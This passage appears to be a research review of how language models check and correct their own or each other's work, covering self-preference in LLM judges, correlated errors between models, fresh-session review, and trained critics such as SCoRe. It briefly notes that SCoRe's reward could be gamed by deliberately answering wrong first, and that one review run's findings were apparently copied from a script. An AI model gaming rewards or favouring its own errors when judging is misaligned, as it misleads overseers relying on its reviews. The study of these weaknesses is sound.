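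An earlier answer may also influence a model simply by being visible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it choose again. They either left its first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Before choosing again, Gemma also received advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. Across these conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first answer and 32.5% when it could not. With the advice blanked out, it never changed an answer it could see.

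This suggests that hiding the earlier answer lets a model choose differently, though not necessarily better. Some of the changes were random variation between attempts. The models also gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. A model may therefore be too reluctant to change an answer that appears in its own turn, and too ready to change it when someone else objects.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

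Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the way models generate text. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state that is multiplied by a matrix with each new token. The product of these matrices describes how the disturbance changes over the whole text. The *spectral radius* of that product, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Under repeated multiplication by the product, all disturbances die away if ρ is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1.

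Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. Another gives the condition for a word such as "Wait" to trigger correction. The word's relative effect on the internal state, κ, must exceed a threshold:

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The proofs do not establish either claim. The main theorem depends on treating an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's turn as a disturbance. In Tsui's experiment, however, the researcher supplied both as fixed text, so this distinction cannot explain his result. The growth of a disturbance also doesn't imply that a model will overlook it, since a larger effect could be easier to detect. The proof even places the effect above the detection threshold before concluding that the model cannot detect it.

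The inequality in the second theorem points the opposite way from the one in its derivation. If ρ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. In the derivation, κ must be below 0.25, but the theorem requires it to be above. When ρ is greater than 1, the threshold is negative and any word would meet the theorem's condition. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the condition is vacuous there, and say that the model first needs reinforcement learning to reduce ρ. But their theory places the blind spot in that same range, and "Wait" worked in Tsui's tests without any training. To reproduce his 89.3% reduction, they set ρ to 0.95, although under their main theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

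Petrova and Vejsiu's experiments do not support their theory. They claim to match the measured percentages with a typical error of 3.2%, but the theory alone can't produce percentages because it predicts only whether a blind spot exists. The 3.2% figure comes from a line fitted to the measurements. Their main results also give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any intervention, which is identical to Tsui's average for 14 models. Elsewhere, they list the four models' blind spots as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. Because these contradictions are unresolved, the paper adds no reliable evidence about why the blind spot occurs.

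### A direct test of fresh-session review

The studies of position suggest that a fresh session should help, but they do not measure how many more flaws the model then finds in a long document. *Cross-Context Review* tests this by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in 30 Korean-language texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Song had the model review every text under four conditions and repeated the experiment three times.

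| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the user's original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly outperformed a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The results therefore suggest using a new session for a repeat review, but they do not establish that a first review also benefits from one.

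The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives based on the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and a single same-session review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. The fresh session's advantage is statistically significant only if that run is included (p = 0.043).

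The experiment may also understate the benefit of a fresh session because its errors were planted, and the results on self-attribution bias suggest that models are most lenient towards mistakes they really made. The fresh sessions also produced reviews in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in the English reviews. However, English may also have helped the model reason.

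A reviewer in a fresh session may miss omissions if it does not receive the user's request. For example, if a user asked for a function that handles empty files and the model forgot to include this, a reviewer that sees only the code may not know that anything is missing. However, supplying the request did not improve the scores in this experiment.

Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the tables. A later session found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the earlier review had missed. These errors occurred naturally, but there was no same-session review of the draft for comparison.

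Even where a fresh session helps, it cannot remove the kind of leniency that *Verification Mirage* found, because the models it tested were already judging answers in fresh sessions.

### Separating position from knowledge

To measure how much position matters in practice, researchers would need natural errors from current models, along with correct answers to measure false alarms. They would place each answer both in the model's own turn and in a new conversation, always with the original request, and test each position with and without an instruction to check the answer. Comparing results with and without the instruction would show how much of the blind spot comes from the lack of a prompt to look again. Comparing the two positions when the instruction is present would show how much a fresh session adds to a request for review.

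The model should also solve each problem again without seeing its earlier answer. If this produces as many right answers as fresh-session review does, the review may be no more useful than a second attempt.

If an error survives every review, researchers could test whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge by asking it about the faulty step alone. For example, if the model carried an extra 1 in a long addition, they could ask it to add just the two digits in the column to the right, which determine whether to carry a 1. A model that gets this right had the knowledge but failed to use it in the review, so a better prompt or training might help. If it gives the same wrong answer each time, it probably lacked the knowledge, and a new session is unlikely to help.

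## Do different models miss different errors?

If a model makes the same error in every session, the remaining option is to ask a different model. That model must find errors that the generator would still miss on a second look. Suppose a generator's work contains 100 errors, and the generator finds 40 of them when it reviews the work in a fresh session. A second such review also finds 40, but 30 are the same, so it adds 10. A different model is a better choice for the second review only if it finds more than 10 new errors without raising many more false alarms.

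If the two reviews were statistically independent, the second would find 40% of the 60 errors that the first missed, for a total of 64. In general, if two independent reviews find shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the errors, the share that at least one of them finds is:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂

Together, real reviews usually find fewer errors than this, because some errors are obvious to every reviewer and others are hard for all of them to find. Models also have *correlated errors*, meaning they make the same errors more often than they would by chance.

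### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards: HuggingFace's, with 349 open models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Averaged over pairs of models, the wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time on HuggingFace, where random choices would have matched 12.7% of the time, and 60% of the time on HELM, where random choices would have matched a third of the time.

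Shared wrong answers do the most harm when a critic checks an answer by solving the problem again. Suppose a generator gets 100 questions wrong and the critic also gets 50 of them wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 50, the critic will approve 30 of the generator's errors. If they matched on only a third, it would approve about 17. On the rest of the 50, the critic will rightly reject the generator's answer but offer another wrong one.

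Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. For HELM, the predicted agreement in percentage points is:

60.2 + 2.2*c* + 5.5*z*₁ + 5.4*z*₂ + 2.6*z*₁*z*₂

Here *c* is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60.2% of their joint errors. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, they would agree on 73.7%. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. Company and architecture mattered more among the open models on HuggingFace. A shared company added 6.6 points there and a shared architecture added 7.6, compared with about 5 for one extra standard deviation of accuracy in both models.

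A developer who pairs an accurate generator with an accurate critic may therefore get two models that make similar errors, even if they come from different companies. Different company names also don't guarantee that two models were developed independently. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

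Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 exam questions. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six more. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed. So few questions cannot explain an average of 60%. But faulty answer keys would probably inflate agreement most among accurate models, because they have fewer real errors left.

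Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak critic can therefore flag a strong generator's correct answers as errors, as well as miss its actual errors.

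These agreement rates are far higher than the 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues also found in Llama-3.1-70B, but the figures have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. A second model can help a great deal if it is right where the generator is wrong, even if the two usually agree when both are wrong.

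### Leniency towards a model's own answers

A critic may also favour its own answers, or answers that resemble what it would write. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this *self-preference* in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model compared its own summary of a news article with one by a person or another model, and the prompt did not name the writers.

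Differences in quality can't fully explain why models preferred their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 50% of the time. These rates add up to 120%, so at least one of the models must be favouring itself. In the experiment, the scores for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, both exceeded 90%, and their self-preference rose with their accuracy. When the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name in one of two collections of articles, but the swap had no clear effect on the other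 collection or on Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation between recognition and self-preference does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

The choices also depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders. More importantly, a model that prefers its own style when choosing between two acceptable summaries may still notice a plain error in its own work.

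*Verification Mirage* tests directly whether different models miss different errors. It had six models judge only wrong answers about medical images, both their own and one another's, in fresh sessions that didn't show which model had written the answer. The models made 122,364 judgements on 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions.

A model that accepts many of its own errors may be lenient towards everyone, or it may write unusually convincing errors. The researchers used a logistic mixed-effects model to separate these explanations. If *p* is the chance that a critic accepts a wrong answer, the model is:

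log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = critic + generator + dataset + own answer + random effects

The critic term measures how lenient a critic is in general, the generator term measures how readily critics accept a given generator's errors, and the dataset term allows for easier and harder question sets. The own-answer term, which the researchers estimated separately for each critic, applies only when the critic and the generator are the same model. The random effects allow for differences between individual questions and inputs, and for a critic finding a particular question unusually easy or hard. Raising *e* to the power of the own-answer term gives an odds ratio, which would be 1 if the critic treated its own errors like other models' errors.

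| Critic | Odds ratio for accepting its own wrong answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |

The prompt hid which model wrote each answer, so identical answers from two models would have produced identical prompts. The extra leniency a model shows towards its own answers must therefore come from what they claim or how they are worded, and it does not require the model to know that it wrote them.

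The critics' general preference for their own answers explains part of the effect. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they favoured their own right answers too, but their preference for their own wrong answers was on average 7.1 percentage points larger (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The models varied widely. Gemma accepted its own wrong answers 36 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10 points more often than other models' right answers. Phi-4's preference for its own answers was larger when they were right.

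A second attempt by the same model rarely helped. When the models answered 1,503 of the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they got 8.3% right. In 75.7% of cases, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. These models therefore seem to hold something like false beliefs about the images, or to misread them the same way each time.

This is the strongest evidence here that a different model can catch errors that the generator would miss even in a fresh session. But a very lenient different model might accept more of the errors than a strict generator would. All six critics were also small, with four to eight billion parameters, and medical images may be unusually hard for them. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

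The paper also describes a way to improve the review without a second model. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. If the answers differ, it writes a neutral question about what in the image would decide between them. In a new session, it sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes. It then matches the observation to one of the two answers without knowing which was the original. With this method, the model accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best rival method. All the rival methods also used a single model, so this test doesn't show whether a separate critic would have done better.

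### Critics from the same family and from other families

A critic can be the generator itself, a related model such as a larger or smaller one in the same series, or a model from another developer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared all three using 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines. The nine sets of tasks ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to science exams.

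They measured how much a critic would help if the generator kept producing answers until the critic accepted one. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

*at*/[*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

The *verifier gain* is this share minus *a*. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a critic accepts 90% of its right answers. If the critic also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 69% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 22 points.

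Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

How similarly two models reason may matter more than whether they belong to the same family. Lu and colleagues measured the similarity between each pair of models' written solutions by converting the solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content. Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. A developer could use such a measure to choose a dissimilar critic before running a full test of its reviews.

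There are several reasons to treat the ranking of the three kinds of critic with caution:

- Averages over other families mix identity with strength. For a model from the strongest family, the generators in other families are weaker on average, so their errors are probably easier to catch and their low accuracy leaves more room for improvement.
- Some generators had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may be why a further self-review added so little.
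- Lu and colleagues count a base model and its further-trained version as different families, although the two learned from the same initial training data.
- Verifier gain can exceed the real benefit. If a generator always gets half the questions right and never gets the other half right, a perfect critic has a gain of 50 points, but no amount of resampling will produce the missing answers. In a test with up to ten attempts per question, the measure did predict actual improvements well.

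Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge, including with critics from other model families. This fits poorly with the argument that a separate critic can correct a generator's false beliefs, because those beliefs should matter most on questions of fact. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it, so an outside critic helps only if it knows the fact.

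### When strength outweighs identity

Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 grade their own and one another's olympiad proofs, so the critics can be compared on the same errors. When judging individual steps, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. Claude caught about 44% of the wrong steps and Gemini about 79%, based on calculations from the published averages.

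GPT-5 is a better choice for checking its own proofs than Claude, a separate critic from another developer. Any advantage Claude had from being a different model was too small to make up for its weakness.

The generator's strength also mattered. All three critics caught errors most easily in the proofs by Claude, the weakest generator. Gemini and GPT-5 both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini may make errors that are hard to see, rather than being lenient towards itself. The researchers did not test whether Gemini's detection rate fell by more on its own proofs than GPT-5's did on the same proofs, which they would need to establish to show that Gemini was more lenient because the proofs were its own.

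The critics showed some sign of self-preference when judging correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance of correct steps varied less with which model had written them. A critic may follow a correct step more easily when the argument resembles its own, which would reduce false alarms. Using a different critic could therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct steps.

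Pandit and colleagues also tested asking the same critic several times. They ran gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, with little reasoning and took a majority vote over 4 to 16 of its judgements. This hardly improved on one judgement. Letting the model reason at length in a single review raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, on a measure that is high only if a critic judges both right and wrong steps well. However, a majority vote discards any error that only a few reviews find, so the voting result does not show how many errors the repeated reviews found altogether.

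### One more review from the same model or another

Song comes closest to testing the practical choice, because he compares what different pairs of reviewers find in the same documents. He reused the 30 items and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, along with its four sets of reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the items. He then added six conditions, in which the outside models GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the items with and without the user's original request. Three reviews of each item in each of the ten conditions made 900 sessions.

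The table gives the F1 scores of the eight conditions in which the reviewer started a new session.

| Reviewer | Saw the text only | Saw the text and the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude's text-only review was not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points, so the two may not be equally good. Gemini Flash scored no higher than Claude, so using a different model did not help when that model was weak.

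#### Working out the overlap

Two reviewers with similar scores may still find different errors. In the first run, with only the text in view, Claude's reviews matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's matched 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they matched:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

If the two reviewers' successes had been independent, we would expect at least one of them to match 56/150 + 64/150 − (56/150 × 64/150), or about 64%, of the errors. That is 96 errors, 11 more than they actually matched, so GPT-5.4 and Claude tended to find the same errors, though each also found many that the other missed.

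Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together matched 64 errors (42.7%), the same number as one GPT-5.4 review. The second Claude review added 8 errors to the 56 from the first, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29. The Claude and GPT-5.4 pair therefore matched 14 percentage points more errors than the two Claude reviews, a statistically significant difference (adjusted p = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

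The extra errors might come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors overall, rather than finding different ones. A fairer comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 items left after excluding one with a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82. This gain of 4.1 points could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3 points). Someone who already has a Claude review would do better to add a GPT-5.4 review than to run Claude again, but someone starting with no reviews might do as well by running GPT-5.4 twice.

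Claude's three text-only runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% for the mixed pair uses the best of these runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. Every mixed pair therefore matched more errors than any Claude pair, but the combinations reuse the same few runs and are not independent tests. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best total by only two errors.

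#### Where each reviewer did better

On code, Claude's text-only review had the highest F1 (40.7%, against 37.2% for the better of the two GPT-5.4 conditions). GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher (30.1–42.1%) than all four Claude conditions (17.4–24.5%). Song suggests that Claude may understand the structure of its own code better, while an outside model brings different expectations to a written explanation. The study used only ten items of each kind and ran no significance tests, so these differences need further research.

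When GPT-5.4 had the user's request, it found 58% of the planted factual errors and 53% of the internal contradictions, while Claude's text-only review found 48% and 37%. Both caught few of the missing functions (21% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude).

An outside model can also introduce its own mistakes. In a rough keyword count, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by outside reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of these, 136 were claims that a feature or tool did not exist.

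#### How far to trust the experiment

Song, the only author, reports several weaknesses in his own study. The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, because a Claude session copied the findings into files. He excluded one suspicious run and describes the rest as unverified. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the results by hand, so a finding on the right line could earn credit even if it described a different problem. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was in. None of its findings mentioned the file of correct answers, but it could still have had access to it.

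The experiment cannot separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from that of its identity, because the strongest outside reviewer was also the only one from OpenAI, and Claude wrote every item. According to the logs, Claude planted the errors on instruction and recorded the right answers. The errors were therefore neither slips nor false beliefs, so the test gives little information about the errors that a separate critic is supposed to be best at catching.

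Song also tested his main comparison on *ReaLMistake*, a public collection of language model responses, each labeled for whether it contains an error. For responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, a self-review plus a review by Claude 3 Opus detected 0.5 percentage points more of the flawed responses than two self-reviews did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The models date from early 2024 or earlier, and the two self-reviews used different prompts, which may have made them less alike. Song concludes that the check neither replicates nor contradicts his result.

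### Separating capability, identity and context

These studies leave capability and identity entangled because each can hide the other. Suppose model A is a strong critic and model B a weaker one, and each is ten points worse at finding its own errors than it would be if another model had made them. Their detection rates might look like this:

| Critic | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% |
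| B | 40% | 40% |

Model B finds 40% of its own errors and 40% of A's, which hides the penalty it has when checking its own work. B's errors are easier to find, and without the penalty it would have found 50% of them. A is better than B at checking A's work, despite A's own penalty. Using A instead of B to check B's work would raise the share of errors found by 30 percentage points, 20 because A is stronger and only 10 because it is a different model.

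With all four cells, researchers can isolate the penalty by adding the two rates for other models' errors, subtracting the two rates for models' own errors, and halving the result: (70 + 40 − 50 − 40)/2 = 10. This cancels out the effects of A being stronger and B's errors being easier. An experiment with a single generator, such as Song's, fills only one column, so researchers can't use it to calculate the penalty this way.

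Song calls for a factorial experiment, which would vary the generator, the reviewer and the context independently. A useful version would need at least four models, two from each of two developers. One model from each developer would be matched for skill at finding errors in work that isn't their own. Each model would answer the same questions, and experts would mark the natural errors. Every model would then review every answer, including the correct ones, to measure false alarms. This would cover reviews by the generator, by the other model from the same developer, and by models of similar and different strength from the other developer.

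Each reviewer would rate each answer in two contexts. In one, the answer would appear in a new conversation. In the other, the conversation that produced the answer would be presented as the reviewer's own, even when another model had written it. Self-attribution bias should raise ratings in the second context, and comparing reviewers would show how much of the rise depends on the reviewer having written the answer. The user's request, the instructions and the amount of computation would have to stay the same throughout. With four generators, four reviewers and two contexts, there would be 32 combinations.

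The analysis could add terms to the formula from *Verification Mirage* for same-family membership, context, and the interaction between context and own answer. In the example with A and B, researchers would need roughly 200 errors from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point penalty, and about four times as many for a five-point penalty.

Running every review twice would also show which pair of reviews finds the most errors: two by the generator, one by the generator and one by its relative, one by the generator and one by an outsider, or two by the outsider. Researchers could first sample each generator's answer many times, as Tan and colleagues did, to separate the errors it always makes from those it makes occasionally. If outsiders of equal strength were better mainly at catching the errors the generator always makes, this would support the argument that a separate critic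 corrects false beliefs. If they were no better than the generator reviewing in a fresh session, a developer could choose the strongest critic without considering who built it.

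## What training does for each kind of critic

Most of the critics compared so far were general-purpose models prompted to review an answer. A developer can also train a model to find or correct errors, which might fix weaknesses that prompting cannot. The developer must then decide whether to train one model both to answer and to criticise, or to train a separate model for each role.

### SCoRe

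*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provided the first strong evidence that training can produce intrinsic self-correction. Its method, SCoRe, trains a single model without a stronger teacher. The model answers a question, receives a standard instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the known right answer, but the model gets no such feedback when it is used after training.

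They first tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice, then trained it on cases where it had corrected a wrong answer. In another version, they trained it on artificial corrections, made by pairing wrong answers with right ones. The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

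| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
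| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training only on real corrections taught the model to change answers but not when to leave them alone. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right made it less likely to spoil right answers, but in one case the model stopped correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call *behaviour collapse*.

They also found a *distribution shift*, meaning that the errors in training differed from those the model later had to correct. As fine-tuning on artificial corrections went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in code, a model fine-tuned this way scored 59.8% at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%, but revising its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%. This may be why fine-tuning on reasoning traces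 worked in Tsui's experiment, where the model had to correct inserted errors.

#### The two stages

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own current answers. But ordinary reinforcement learning also led to behaviour collapse. On the training problems, a model gets full reward whether it corrects a wrong first answer or gets the first answer right and repeats it, and the model soon learned to rarely change its answer.

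SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

1. The program rewards only the second answer. A strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model, so it can earn more only by improving the second.
2. The program rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where α is a positive number that is ideally above 1.

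With α set to 2, a model earns a total of 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, it could therefore gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. The results show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

#### How large the gain was

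The paper's main result, a 15.6-point gain, is the difference training made to the effect of revision. Revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed about 2% of its right ones to wrong, so revision would raise accuracy if initial accuracy were below about 86%. For the untrained model, that threshold was about 24%.

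Training the model only to improve its first answer raised that answer's accuracy to 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer was 2.6 points more accurate, or 13 more problems correct in 500, and took an extra call to the model. In a fairer comparison, both methods used 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while writing 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5%. Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage over voting when they tested debate between prompted models.

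SCoRe's revisions raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 52.4% to 64.6%, or 20 more problems solved. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and further rounds may help less.

#### What came after

SCoRe is now a baseline for newer methods. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) retrains it for comparison on two other models. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does the same with two seven-billion-parameter models and finds that revision gains only 1.3 and 2.7 points.

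SCoRe also never prompts the model to say what was wrong with its first answer, so a supervisor gets a new answer but no critique. Later methods usually train the judgement directly. According to *FABSVer* (2026), they typically use reinforcement learning to train one model to solve problems and judge its own solutions, with a separate reward for each. Chen and colleagues reward a judgement when it matches the answer key, even if the solution was wrong.

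### Out-of-date errors

Distribution shift affects any critic whose training data is older than the answers it reviews. Bao and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning a model in three rounds. In each round, they collected the current model's solutions, had a larger model write critiques of them, and trained the next version on all the critiques so far. They then had each round's model criticise solutions from every round. The table shows the accuracy of the critiques for Qwen2.5-7B.

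| Critic | Solutions from round 1 | Solutions from round 2 | Solutions from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 model | 25.1% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Round 2 model | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 model | 30.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |

The round 3 model was better at criticising its predecessor's solutions than its own. Part of the difference must come from difficulty, because every critic did worst on the round 3 solutions. But difficulty cannot explain why accuracy on the round 2 solutions rose from 26.2% to 32.5% once a critic had trained on them. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise either, since the round 3 model was no better than the round 2 model on the oldest solutions.

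In another experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one model on critiques of a fixed set of solutions and had another criticise solutions it wrote during training. The first model's test accuracy rose and then fell, while the second's improved until it levelled off.

Artificial errors add a further mismatch, because a generator may never make mistakes like the bugs that people inserted to train CriticGPT. A shared model that learns both roles at once has an advantage here because, as *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, it always has its own latest answers to practise on. But a developer can also give a separate critic fresh answers by training it together with the generator. TANGO, which *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) cites as an alternative to its own method, trains the two models this way.

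### Training one model to criticise its own work

Three methods include critique in training, and in each the trained model criticises its own answers. *Critic-CoT* uses fine-tuning and focuses on the critic's role, while *Stepwise Think-Critique* and Bao and colleagues' on-policy self-play use reinforcement learning to improve answers and critiques together.

#### Critic-CoT

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-70B to go through a solution step by step, mark the first wrong step and redo the work from there. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first set of critiques. The researchers kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the revision that followed it reached the correct answer, and a critique of a correct solution only if it found no error. The trained model then produced more training examples from its own solutions.

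In a manual check of 200 of the critiques of wrong solutions, about 85% identified the first error and the reason for it. The rest had passed the filter despite failing to do this, which shows that a right final answer does not guarantee a sound critique.

The training mostly improved the model's first answers. On 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 57.6% before any critique, and revision added only 0.2 points. The critiques helped more when the model wrote 512 solutions and discarded those in which it found an error. A vote among the remaining solutions scored 68.4%, compared with 65.4% for a vote among all 512.

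Zheng and colleagues showed that the missing skill was criticism by leaving out parts of the training data. After revision, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 49.8% for a model trained only to revise, but rose from 52.8% to 55.8% for one trained only to criticise. This agrees with Tyen and colleagues' evidence that prompted models fail mainly at finding errors.

After training only on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, the model found more errors, catching 93.7% of wrong solutions. But about a third of the solutions it flagged were correct, and revision lowered its accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%.

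#### Stepwise Think-Critique

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique and a verdict after every step of its reasoning. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. One reward depended on whether the final answer was right. Another, applied only to the words of the critiques, depended on whether the model's verdict on that answer was right.

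| Training | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 98.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no reward for verdicts | 21.2% | 95.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a reward for verdicts | 42.6% | 89.8% |

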